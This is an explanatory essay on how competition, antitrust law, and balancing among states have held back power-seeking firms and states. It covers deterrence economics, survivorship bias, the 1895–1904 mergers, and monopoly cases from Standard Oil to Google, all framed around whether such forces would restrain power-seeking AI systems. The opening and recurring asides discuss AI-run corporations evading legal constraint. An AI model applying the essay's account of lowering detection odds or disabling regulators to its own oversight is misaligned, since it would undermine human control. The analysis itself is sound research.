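# How well markets, courts and rival states have constrained power-seeking firms and states, and what that suggests about AI

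## What it means to select against power-seeking organizations

A power-seeking organization is a firm, state or agency that tries to gain more control over resources or other actors than its rivals or the rules would freely grant. Examples include a manufacturer that buys its competitors' only supplier to starve them and a kingdom that invades a neighbour's province. The old question of whether anything reliably stops such organizations now bears on artificial intelligence, because some writers expect the forces that hold back ambitious firms to hold back ambitious AI systems too. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson thinks the most likely future resembles "lawful capitalism", with law and competition pushing the suppliers of AI to keep their systems in line. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes corporations that humans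 own and AI systems run. It argues that such a corporation would generally obey the law even if none of the AI systems inside it cared about law, since every judgment against it would reduce the money and computing power it needs for its own ends. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* observes that corporations already seek power and that people more or less keep them under control.

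Firms are only part of the record behind these expectations, and anyone who argues from organizations to AI has to count states too. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to the AI Impacts essay, objects that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and that some past governments seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on many people. The reply leaves open whether the record of governments supports or undermines the case for worry about AI.

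Organizations seek power to different degrees. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* considers strategies that would serve almost any goal, such as securing one's own survival, and finds that corporations follow some of them some of the time. Executives can be lazy even when they face competition, and employees will not go to any length to save the company. Most firms in the historical record have therefore sought power half-heartedly, though a few have been determined.

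A constraint is anything outside an organization that makes its power-seeking fail, reverses its gains, or leaves it worse off for trying. Markets are the most familiar constraint. A firm that overcharges loses customers to cheaper rivals, even if no official notices or proves anything. Competition constrains the firm less once it has shut those rivals out.

Antitrust law forbids cartels, which are agreements among competitors to fix prices, share markets or rig bids. It also forbids monopolization, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals rather than by winning customers. Courts can fine a monopolist, break it up or order it to change its conduct. Many cases end in a consent decree, a settlement with a government that a court enforces as an order.

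Fraud law punishes gains from deception, such as false accounts or invented sales. It also helps markets select against bad companies, because customers and investors won't know to leave one if it has deceived them.

States are constrained more loosely, because no court with a police force has authority over them. Other states therefore have to restrain conquest (taking another state's territory by force to keep it). When one state threatens to dominate the whole system of states (hegemony), the others can try to prevent this by arming or allying against it (balancing). Since 1945, states have also widely professed a territorial integrity norm, the rule that borders may not be changed by force.

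Firms, unlike states, face an authority far stronger than themselves, and this explains some of their good behaviour. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* notes that no government would let a large company keep its own nuclear arsenal, and calls it plausible that some companies would keep one if they could.

### Deterrence, correction and selection

People who say that "the system worked" may mean any of three things. Deterrence means that an organization does not try to gain power because it expects to end up worse off. Correction means that an organization gains power for a while, but someone then takes it away. Selection against power-seeking means that organizations that seek power aggressively survive less often or grow more slowly than comparable ones that do not, so the aggressive type becomes rarer.

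One effect can be strong where the others are missing. Suppose a court orders a cartel to repay what it overcharged, and the members pay and keep growing as before. The court has corrected the harm without selecting against the firms. If managers at other companies read about the case and conclude that cartels usually get away with it, the case hasn't deterred them either. If deterrence were perfect, there would be no cartels to prosecute, and a historian who counted only convictions would find no evidence of constraint.

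The effects also depend on different features of the organization. Deterrence works only on someone who looks ahead, and only if the penalty falls on whoever makes the decision. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for a murder by an employee but could never punish the employee. The company usually could not foresee the murder, and the employee, who could easily prevent it, would have no legal incentive to do so. A similar problem arises when a company's shareholders bear a fine years after the responsible manager has left with a bonus.

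Selection requires no foresight. In Arbel and colleagues' proposal, badly governed AI-run corporations waste their resources, run out of money and computing power, and fail, while those that happened to organize themselves coherently survive. This process removes disorganized corporations, but a well-organized one with large ambitions survives easily, so deterrence has to keep it lawful. The same caution applies to markets in general, because competition rewards whatever makes a firm grow, which may or may not include restraint.

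### Five outcomes

Five results, ordered from most to least constrained, describe these cases better than the labels "stopped" and "not stopped", which leave out most of what happened to an organization.

| Outcome | For a firm | For a state |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | It dissolves or passes wholly into other hands | Its regime falls or it loses independence |
| Cut back | It loses a large part of its business or its dominant position | It gives up the territory it took, or more |
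| Penalized but left in place | It pays or accepts rules of conduct, and keeps its position | It suffers sanctions or losses, and keeps the territory |
| Tolerated | Rivals and authorities know, and do nothing that costs it much | Other states protest and go on as before |
| Victorious | It keeps the position and bends the rules in its favour | It keeps the territory and others accept the new border |

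The term "victorious" covers regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture is worse than escaping the constraint once, because it disables the constraint.

The outcome of any one case depends on when it is assessed, so each outcome should be recorded with a date. A monopolist can be tolerated for twenty years, pay a fine, and lose half its business a decade later. Recording it as "cut back" would be correct but would overstate how well the law worked, because the owners kept thirty years of profits.

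### When an offence does not pay

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The theory explains offending by differences in costs and benefits rather than by any special psychology, so it is easy to apply to firms.

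Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U turns money into satisfaction. For an offender who is neutral towards risk, U drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Write G for the gain over the best lawful alternative and S for the whole penalty, including any gain the offender has to hand back. The offence then does not pay if

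pS ≥ G.

If one offence in three leads to a penalty, p is 1/3 and the penalty has to be at least three times the gain to deter the offence. If a cartel earns its members $30 million and a court takes back only that amount when they are caught, their expected profit is still $20 million, because two times out of three they keep everything. The court would have to take $90 million to eliminate the expected profit. Courts can therefore take back the gains in every detected case and still completely fail to deter cartels.

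Delay increases the penalty needed. At an interest rate of 7%, money roughly doubles in ten years, so a penalty that arrives a decade after the gain must be nearly six times the gain to have the same effect.

Whether a government should raise the chance of conviction (p) or the severity of punishment (S) depends partly on offenders' attitudes to risk. Becker shows that the two are interchangeable for a risk-neutral offender, while one who likes risk responds more to p and one who dislikes it responds more to S. He cites studies of seven felonies in the United States in which p usually had the larger effect. Those were crimes such as burglary and assault, so the finding may not apply to boards of directors.

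Becker remarks that a society that cared only about deterrence could prevent almost all crime by raising the probability of conviction close to 1 and setting punishments above the gain from offending. But it would have to pay for the investigators, courts and prisons. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarizes the argument that because enforcement is costly, there is an optimal amount of crime, which minimizes society's total loss. Authorities therefore let some offences pass to save money, and the organizations that benefit from them go unpunished.

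If offenders are risk-neutral, Becker's model favours catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily, since high penalties cost less than large police forces. He sees a tendency of this kind in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where punishment was severe and the chance of capture was low.

Raising a fine adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what the offender owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this limit for accidents. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court finds it owes. Somebody with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either takes everything. In Shavell's model, such a party takes too little care, and one with few enough assets takes none. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility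 with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it can never lose more than the $100 million.

The same reasoning applies to deliberate offences. Deterrence requires a penalty of G/p, so no fine can deter an offender whose assets at the time of judgment, including whatever is left of the gain, are less than that. The cartel members in the example would need combined assets of $90 million for a fine to deter them. If they have only $60 million, they go ahead, because their expected loss is at most $20 million and their gain is $30 million. If p is 1/10 instead of 1/3, the necessary fine rises to $300 million, and companies that could have paid $90 million may be judgment-proof. Deterrence depends on an organization's assets relative to the possible gain, so a big company pursuing a still bigger market is in the same position as a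 small swindler.

The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when offenders are unlikely to be held liable or cannot pay. Because both problems have this effect, legal scholars long used the terms for them as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose to distinguish them. The distinction matters in practice because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of being held liable, up to the limit of the offender's assets, but does not help when the offender cannot pay.

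Shavell reviews the other remedies, each of which has limits. A legislature can extend liability to a party with money, such as a parent company, which helps if that party can control the offender. It can regulate conduct directly, provided the regulator knows what to require. Prison deters people who have no assets to lose, but it is expensive. The remaining remedies are minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that both may shut out parties with low assets who ought to take part, and that insurance weakens the incentive to reduce risk when the insurer cannot observe how careful its client is. Insurance is also poorly suited to power-seeking because contracts that cover conduct against public policy may be void.

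A state that conquers its neighbour is judgment-proof because no court can enforce a penalty against it. But Becker's formula has a more serious gap, which applies to both firms and states. It assumes that offenders can't change p, the probability of punishment. Many power-seekers want influence that would lower p, such as a friendly regulator or the defeat of the only neighbour strong enough to retaliate. They face a heavy penalty if they fail and almost none if they succeed, so a threat that looks adequate under the formula may deter only those who doubt their chances.

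### Growth and removal

The effects of selection are hard to judge by intuition. In an invented example, aggressive firms grow 8% a year, restrained firms grow 5%, and each type starts with half of an industry. If nobody interferes, the aggressive firms hold about two thirds of the industry after 25 years and 80% after 50.

Now let some constraint remove a fraction h of the aggressive firms every year, regardless of their size. The two types keep pace if

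1.08 × (1 − h) = 1.05,

which gives an h of about 2.8%. Below that rate the aggressive type gains share, and above it the type dwindles. The figure sounds small, but it compounds. Of a hundred aggressive firms, about 76 would have to fall within fifty years merely to keep the type's share where it began.

Suppose the authorities bring down 1% of the aggressive firms each year. Around forty of the hundred firms then fail over the half-century, yet the aggressive type's share of the industry rises from 50% to about 71%. A handful of famous collapses is therefore weak evidence that overreach ends badly, because the conclusion also depends on how many aggressive firms there were and how fast the survivors grew.

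The threshold depends a good deal on the assumptions. If aggression adds only one percentage point of growth, removing just under 1% of aggressive firms a year is enough. If aggression drives customers away so that growth drops below 5%, competition shrinks these firms' share of the market without any removals. Cutting a firm in half counts as half a removal, but breaking it up has no effect if an equally aggressive rival buys the pieces. The example also assumes that firms never change their behavior. Real managers copy tactics that seem to be profitable, so restrained firms may turn aggressive long before anyone drives them out.

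### Successes nobody detects and failures nobody records

Even a careful count of cases is misleading if historians are more likely to learn about some kinds of cases than others. Two errors matter here, and they bias the count in opposite directions.

Undetected successes make constraints look stronger than they are. A cartel that nobody exposes never enters the court records, so those records cover only offenders who were caught. The size of the error depends on the detection rate, the share of offences that come to light, which researchers have estimated for corporate fraud. The error should be smaller for conquest, because annexing a province is very hard to hide.

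Failed attempts to gain power often go unrecorded, which makes the constraints on power look weaker than they are. Business histories cover the companies that became giants and leave out the would-be monopolists that ran out of money in their second year. *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) shows that a risky practice with no relation to performance across all firms can seem to improve performance among the survivors. Suppose two hundred firms start at the same size. A hundred bold firms each have an equal chance of tripling in size or going bankrupt, and a hundred cautious firms each grow by half. The average result is the same for both groups. But an observer who arrives later sees only the fifty surviving bold firms, each twice as large as a cautious one, and concludes that boldness improves performance.

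These errors need not cancel out. Suppose there are 300 working cartels, and the authorities detect 100 and break up 80. Someone who counted only the court cases would conclude that the law stops 80% of cartels, but it stops 80 of 300, or 27%. If another 200 attempts collapsed early because the members cheated one another, then 280 of 500 attempts failed, or 56%, and most of those failures had nothing to do with the law. The failure rate, and the constraint that appears responsible for it, therefore depend on which attempts are counted.

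How a sample was chosen matters more than its size. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to give a starting estimate for it. A list of celebrated trials or fallen empires makes a poor reference class because its cases were selected for their fame. It is safer to set the selection rule before looking at the results, for instance by taking all the largest companies of a given year and following each to its end, or by taking every seizure of territory above a certain size. Such a rule includes dull cases as well as dramatic ones, but it still misses attempts that failed before they grew large enough to meet the threshold.

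## Whether competition wears down dominant firms

Competition restrains power-seeking firms only where seeking power loses them money. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight when they were just lucky.

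A firm also passes the test just by doing better than its actual competitors, even if none of them tries hard. The source of its profit doesn't matter. A manufacturer that halves its costs passes, and so does one that buys the only source of a raw material and doubles its price. Alchian also expects firms to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which would include shutting out rivals if that has been profitable.

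Long survival proves little about skill or power. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. We can't tell how much of a century-old company's survival is due to luck unless we know how many companies started at the same time.

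### How long companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It measures a company's life from its first reported sales to its last. Half of any group of companies died within about ten years, and old companies were roughly as likely to die in a given year as young ones.

Company deaths are a weaker constraint than this suggests, because far more of them come from mergers and acquisitions (45.1%) than from bankruptcy (4.5%) or liquidation (3.5%). Most of the remaining companies left the stock market or stopped reporting for other reasons. When one company buys another, the factories usually keep running, the old owners receive cash or shares, and the buyer takes over the market position. The buyer may end up with more power than the two firms had separately.

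Large companies also last much longer than the average listed company. Hannah (1999), in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"*, took the hundred largest industrial companies in the world in 1912 and traced each to 1995 or its end. By 1995, 48 had disappeared and 19 were still among the hundred largest. At the death rate that Daepp and colleagues found, fewer than one of the hundred would have been left. The two studies define death somewhat differently, but not by enough to explain the gap. The companies in London's FTSE 100 index lie in between. According to *On the Mortality of Companies*, 53 of those in the index in 1984 were missing from it in 2021, again counting takeovers as deaths.

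A company can survive and still lose power, so Hannah also measured size. He adjusted each company's stock market value for the rise in American industrial share prices, so that a company that kept pace with the market scores 1. For acquired companies, he generally used the purchase price. The median company scored 0.4, meaning it lost more than half its value relative to the market. Only 35 of the hundred were larger in 1995, or when they disappeared, than in 1912.

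For selection, however, the group's total value matters more than how the typical company did. Hannah's average score, weighted by size in 1912, is 1.2, and it is still 1.0 if every company that disappeared is counted as worth nothing. So the 52 survivors alone were worth about as much in 1995, relative to the market, as all hundred had been in 1912. Most of the giants shrank or vanished, but a few, such as Procter & Gamble and Du Pont, grew so much that the group as a whole kept up with the market. Hannah cautions that many of them issued new shares to buy other companies, so the scores overstate how well their investors did. That matters less here, since buying other companies is one way to gain power.

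A company can keep its position even through bankruptcy. Texaco was under bankruptcy protection in 1987, yet only four of Hannah's hundred companies grew more.

### The mergers of 1895–1904

Hannah's companies had already proved themselves by 1912, but the American merger wave at the turn of the century shows what happened to firms that had only just become dominant. A depression from 1893 to 1897 set off price wars in industries with high fixed costs, and agreements to stop them kept collapsing. From 1895 the courts treated price-fixing as illegal but mergers as lawful, so manufacturers merged. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations. A table of company deaths would make these mergers look like mass business failure. By her conservative estimate, half of the combinations began with more than 40% of their market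 and a third with more than 70%.

Most of the combinations soon lost their dominance. Lamoreaux showed in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* that they were usually less efficient than the new rivals that appeared almost immediately. When they raised prices, they drew in still more entrants. Dominance lasted where a combination could block entry. Lamoreaux's most dramatic example is US Steel, whose control of iron ore let it lead a small group of producers for decades.

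A falling market share can be misleading, because a firm may give up share to hold on to power. *Bigness in Antitrust* (Lamoreaux 2020) describes how US Steel adapted to the antitrust laws by letting its share slip below 50% in all its major markets while controlling entry through purchases and leases.

How often the mergers failed depends on what counts as failure. Markham (1955), in *Survey of the Evidence and Findings on Mergers*, reviews Shaw Livermore's study of 328 of them. Of these, 146 (45%) succeeded as businesses, 141 (43%) failed, and the other 41 struggled or needed a rescue. Livermore (1935), in *The Success of Industrial Mergers*, wrote that more than half succeeded, which fits those figures only if the struggling companies count as successes. He attributed only 16 of the 146 clear successes to monopoly or unfair practices, and the rest to factors such as better management,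 new products and strong brands.

Fewer mergers gained control of their markets than succeeded as businesses. Markham estimates that about 71 mergers gained 40% or more of their markets, or one in five of those that looked like attempts at monopoly. *Factories of Ideas* (Creanza 2025) takes a nearly identical number, 72, from Lamoreaux's book. So about 70 dominant firms make up a fifth of Livermore's list and nearly half of Lamoreaux's. Markham suspects that promoters arranged many of the other mergers mainly to profit from selling the shares. If so, their collapse is better evidence about overpriced shares than about monopolists.

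Creanza also disputes how far competition recovered. Many of the combinations counted as failures stayed in business with poor earnings or after a restructuring, and the merged firm often remained the largest of a few big producers. He cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that a disproportionate number of today's largest American firms date from 1880–1920. On the outcome scale, entrants cut back most of the combinations but removed few of the dominant ones.

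### A slow decline can still pay

A dominant firm may let its market share decline gradually because doing so is most profitable. It can charge a high price and collect the extra profit while rivals enter and grow. Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat (1984), in *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929*, applied a theory of this kind to 42 once-dominant American manufacturers. The theory predicts that higher barriers to entry bring both higher profits and a slower loss of share, and their statistical results were largely consistent with this.

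An invented example shows how much a temporary monopoly can be worth. Suppose a firm earns $100 million in monopoly profit in the first year, the profit then shrinks by a fraction d every year, and the interest rate is r. The whole stream is worth

$100 million / (r + d).

At an interest rate of 7%, a permanent monopoly (d = 0) is worth about $1,430 million. If entrants take away 5% of the profit each year, the monopoly is still worth $833 million, or 58% as much, even though almost none of the profit remains after fifty years. If they take 20% a year, it is worth $370 million. A monopoly can therefore be worth seeking even if competition eventually ends every one, and its value depends largely on how fast entrants take the profit.

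### Concentration and markups

American data from the past century show little sign that competition has dispersed economic activity. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found that the top 1% of American corporations held a steadily rising share of assets and sales between 1918 and 2018. *Some Facts about Dominant Firms*, however, finds that dominant American firms have not become larger or more productive since 1960. Both findings may be right, since the top 1% includes thousands of companies that don't dominate any market. National shares are also a poor measure of competition in any one market. If a large retailer opens shops in towns that had only one shop, national concentration rises but local customers have more choice.

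Economists have therefore tried to measure market power from prices. A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21% above this cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median markup hardly changed. The average rose because companies with already high markups raised them further, and because sales shifted towards such companies.

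Since accounts do not report the cost of one more unit, the method infers it:

markup = output elasticity × (sales / spending on variable inputs).

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1% more of those inputs, such as materials and production labour. If the elasticity is 0.85 and the inputs cost 70% of sales, the markup is 0.85/0.70, or 1.21. If the inputs' cost falls to 53% of sales, the markup rises to 1.60.

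Critics object that firms have moved spending from production to marketing, management and software. This lowers recorded production costs and raises the estimated markup, even if a firm has gained no power over its price. When critics counted these expenses as variable inputs, most of the increase in markups disappeared. De Loecker and his co-authors reply that much of this spending is overhead, which doesn't vary with output. They add that average profits rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%, so higher prices did more than cover extra overhead.

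Another problem with the elasticity is that most accounts record sales in dollars, not the quantity of goods. A firm that raises its price then looks as if it had produced more, and the formula may no longer measure the markup at all. Defenders of the method answer that this distorts the level of markups more than the differences between firms or over time. The 61% figure is therefore less trustworthy than the claim that some large firms pulled away from the rest. Even a correct markup would not show whether a firm excluded its rivals or made a better product. *Some Facts about Dominant Firms* finds that the leaders' contribution to productivity growth has fallen by more than a third since 2000, which makes it harder to attribute the whole rise in markups to efficiency.

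### Buying a future rival

A dominant firm can also buy an entrant before it becomes a threat. Young companies are often bought anyway. *Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016* reports that buyers had acquired 94 of the 319 newly listed biotechnology companies in its sample by the end of 2016, while only ten had gone into bankruptcy or liquidation. Most such purchases are probably harmless or useful, since a large drug company can pay for trials that a small one can't afford.

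*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for acquisitions meant to end a rival's project. It compared two groups of acquired drug projects, those that overlapped with the buyer's existing products and those that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue the overlapping projects, especially when they faced little competition or their own patents had many years to run. If buyers were only dropping bad drugs, overlap should not matter so much. The study estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were meant to end the rival's project, and that these were unusually common just below the size at which a buyer must notify the antitrust authorities.

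The percentage is small, but these few cases may matter a lot because one successful entrant can be enough to end a monopoly. They are also nearly invisible in the records discussed above, where each appears as an ordinary merger that made the small company's owners richer, with no trace of the product that would have competed.

### Where dominance lasts

Ease of entry is a better guide than size to which dominant firms faded and which lasted. Entry is hard when the dominant firm controls a scarce input, as US Steel did with ore. Rules that restrict entry can also make it hard. Faccio and McConnell find that political connections do most to keep large firms large when such rules are in place.

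For competition to constrain a dominant firm, customers also need something else to buy. Markham compares two combinations that each controlled a small part of national capacity. American Ice owned 80% of the ice capacity along the Hudson and Kennebec rivers and at first had considerable power over its market, because ice did not travel far. National Candy held about 55% of the capacity in ten Midwestern cities but probably had little power, because sweets from elsewhere could easily reach its customers.

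New technology can undermine dominant firms, but they can also produce it themselves. Lamoreaux blames US Steel's long dominance for leaving the industry unprepared for technical advances abroad, which eventually undermined its protected position. International Harvester, which merged the main makers of harvesting machines in 1902, started with about 90% of American production of grain binders. It raised its prices substantially, but its patents also rose from about 13 a year to 48. Creanza finds that merged firms that already held patents roughly quadrupled their patenting compared with firms that had not merged, partly by setting up research laboratories.

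The wider effect depended on the field. Creanza estimates that the merger wave increased breakthrough inventions by about 30% in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, but reduced them by nearly 7% elsewhere. In new fields far from science, the presence of merged firms made a first breakthrough less likely. Those were fields where an outsider without a laboratory might have had the best chance of overtaking an established company.

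## Monopoly cases from Standard Oil to Google and Meta

Competition does little to restrain a firm that has blocked entry to its market, so that task falls mostly to antitrust law. The best-known American monopolization cases run from Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911, to Google and Meta, whose cases go before an appeals court in January 2027. AT&T is the only other firm among them that the law has broken up. IBM and Microsoft lost much of their power without being broken up, and historians and economists still dispute why.

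### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal for a firm to monopolize a trade, but not to have a monopoly or charge a monopoly price. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court required proof that the firm had monopoly power in a defined market and had deliberately gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, good management or luck.

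The plaintiff starts by defining the market. Economists usually ask whether a single seller of everything in the proposed market could profitably raise the price by about 5%. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $60 to make. Raising the price to $105 gains $5 on every unit still sold and loses $40 on every unit no longer sold, so the increase is profitable if sales fall by less than 5/45, or 11%. If sales would fall by more, customers have good substitutes, so the economist adds the closest one to the market and repeats the test.

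This test can go wrong when the firm is already a monopolist. It has probably raised its price until any further increase would drive too many customers away, so poor substitutes look like real competition. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a case that Du Pont won in 1956. Du Pont made about three quarters of American cellophane, but the Supreme Court counted all flexible wrapping materials as one market, and cellophane made up less than a fifth of it.

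Next, the plaintiff must show monopoly power in that market, usually with evidence of a large market share and barriers that keep rivals out. Judge Learned Hand's rule of thumb, from the case against the aluminium producer Alcoa (1945), was that 90% of a market is enough, 60% or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is too little.

The plaintiff must also distinguish exclusion from ordinary competition, though one act can be both. When Microsoft added a web browser to Windows, customers got a free browser and a rival browser company lost customers. The appeals court in the Microsoft case (2001) set out steps for judging such conduct. The plaintiff must first show that the conduct harmed competition, not just one competitor. The defendant may then give a legitimate reason for it, such as lower costs. If that reason holds up, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

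Finally, the conduct must have contributed to the monopoly. A court can find liability if the conduct could reasonably have made a significant contribution. The Microsoft court kept this standard low because nobody can reconstruct how a market would have looked without the conduct, and because a stricter rule would encourage monopolists to exclude rivals earlier. But it wanted a clearer causal link for a breakup.

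Each step depends on documents the defendant holds and on economists each side hires. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 over its control of the iPhone. In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing about how recent a document must be before Apple has to hand it over (Mendes 2026, *Apple and DOJ at impasse over document cutoff in antitrust lawsuit*). If the plaintiff wins on liability, a separate trial on remedies usually follows, and then an appeal that can send parts of the case back to the start. The defendant usually keeps its monopoly profits while the case continues.

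### Seven cases

| Case | Conduct at issue | Conduct → suit → remedy | What the court ordered | The firm's power afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Secret railway rebates, buying out refiners, control of pipelines | 1872 → 1906 → 1911 (39 years) | Division into 34 companies | Successors slowly became rivals | Cut back (1911) |
| AT&T | Obstructing rival long-distance carriers and equipment makers | 1969 → 1974 → 1984 (15 years) | Loss of its local telephone companies, by consent decree | Share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to little more than half by the mid-1990s | Cut back (1984) |
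| IBM | Selling computers, software and service as one package; models and prices aimed at particular rivals | 1964 → 1969 → none (dropped in 1982, after 18 years) | Nothing | Kept large computers, lost control of the wider industry | Tolerated (1982) |
| Microsoft | Contracts and software design that kept rival browsers off PCs | 1995 → 1998 → 2002 (7 years) | A breakup, reversed in 2001; then rules of conduct | Kept Windows, missed smartphones | Penalized but left in place (2002) |
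| Google, search | Paying to be the default search engine | 2005 → 2020 → 2025 (20 years) | Sharing data and search results with rivals | Still dominant; both sides have appealed | Penalized but left in place (2026) |
| Google, advertising technology | Tying its ad exchange to its ad server | 2009 → 2023 → pending (17 years so far) | An end to the tie, and connections to rivals | Keeps both products | Penalized but left in place (2026) |
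| Meta | Buying Instagram and WhatsApp | 2012 → 2020 → none (lost by the government in 2025, after 13 years) | Nothing | Keeps both apps, competes with TikTok and YouTube | Tolerated (2025) |

The starting years are approximate, because exclusion seldom begins on a clear date, but in four of the seven cases more time passed before the suit than after it. The government sued Standard Oil after 34 years, though the Sherman Act did not exist for the first 18. Google had been paying Apple for 15 years to be the default search engine when the Justice Department sued. In these cases, suing earlier would therefore have helped more than shortening the trials.

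Delay also lets a monopolist keep most of the value of its monopoly. At an interest rate of 7%, a steady monopoly profit that ends after seven years is worth 38% as much as one that lasts forever. If it ends after 15 years it is worth 64% as much, and after 20 years 74%. A firm that expected to be broken up as AT&T was, and to keep everything it earned until then, would still have had a good reason to monopolize.

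The breakups of Standard Oil and AT&T separated companies that were already legally distinct. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the shares of its subsidiaries, and the decree required it to distribute those shares to its own shareholders. John D. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the parent, ended up with about a quarter of each company. AT&T's local telephone companies already had their own accounts, staff and territories. The AT&T decree grouped them into seven regional companies, which took about three quarters of AT&T's assets.

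The government's monopoly case against IBM went to trial in 1975, took about 700 days in court and produced more than 100,000 pages of transcript. In January 1982 William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, dropped the case as without merit. On the same day he announced the settlement that broke up AT&T.

In the Microsoft case, the trial judge ordered a breakup in June 2000, just over two years after the suit was filed. A year later the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out the breakup and removed the judge from the case, who had privately discussed it with reporters. The settlement that followed let PC makers feature rival software and required Microsoft to disclose technical information to competitors. Microsoft also paid to settle private suits, including $750 million to AOL Time Warner, which by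 then owned the rival browser company Netscape.

### Google after the verdicts

Google has lost two monopolization trials but has not had to sell anything. One, the advertising technology case, concerns two products that website publishers use to sell advertising space. Google's publisher ad server, DFP, selects which advertisement a page shows, and its exchange, AdX, runs the auctions. Publishers that wanted live bids from AdX had to use DFP. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had monopolized the markets for both products and unlawfully tied them together.

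Her remedies decision is dated September 2026, 17 months later. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, the government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code for DFP's final auction and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema refused all three. Applying the Microsoft test, she found that lawful causes had contributed substantially to Google's position. These included the advertisers it drew from its search engine, acquisitions that regulators had cleared, and years of investment. She also found that the government had not shown a strong enough link between the tie and the monopoly.

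Practical problems also weighed against forcing Google to sell AdX. The government never named a viable buyer, and AdX depends on Google systems containing more than 100 million lines of code. Moving comparable systems has taken companies five to eight years, while Google could carry out the conduct rules within 15 months. The court also found that Google had made the two products harder to separate in 2018 by combining them on one platform. A dominant firm can therefore make itself harder to break up before the authorities act.

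The government's remaining argument was that nobody could trust Google to run the exchange fairly. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes Brinkema's answer that a lack of trust cannot justify a forced sale. Courts presume that companies will obey their orders, and she expected the threat of contempt proceedings and private lawsuits to make Google comply. A monitor with access to Google's documents, staff and source code will check its compliance.

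Besides telling Google to stop, the order requires it to connect AdX to rival ad servers and to Prebid, an open-source tool for collecting bids, and to let websites take their data elsewhere. Google must also let websites set different minimum prices on different exchanges. The government's own expert estimated that this last change alone would reduce AdX's cut from 20% to about 16.6%, so a website selling $100 of advertising would keep about $3.40 more.

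The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory. It stressed the court's view that a remedy must seek to end the monopoly and deny the firm the gains from its conduct, including profits. Yet the court refused to make Google pay half its net revenue from the two products into an escrow fund, so Google keeps its past profits unless private plaintiffs win them. The first private trial is due in April 2027, and Google plans to ask the court to pause it during its appeal (Perlman, 2026, *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*).

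Even the agreed remedies leave room for delay. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* compares the competing drafts of the final judgment that the two sides filed in early October 2026. The judgment takes effect 60 days after the judge signs it. From then, the department wants AdX connected to Prebid within six months everywhere, while Google wants twelve months and up to 24 more outside the United States. If the judge had signed Google's version at the start of 2027, websites abroad might have waited until 2030, halfway through a six-year decree. Some of the banned practices have already ended. One let AdX see rival bids before making its own, and Google had dropped it before the order.

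The search case is further along, but rivals have gained little from it so far. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly through exclusive contracts with companies such as Apple. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to supply competitors with data and search results, but refused to make it sell its browser, Chrome. In October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, preparations for carrying it out were still dragging on, and Mehta said he was concerned (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

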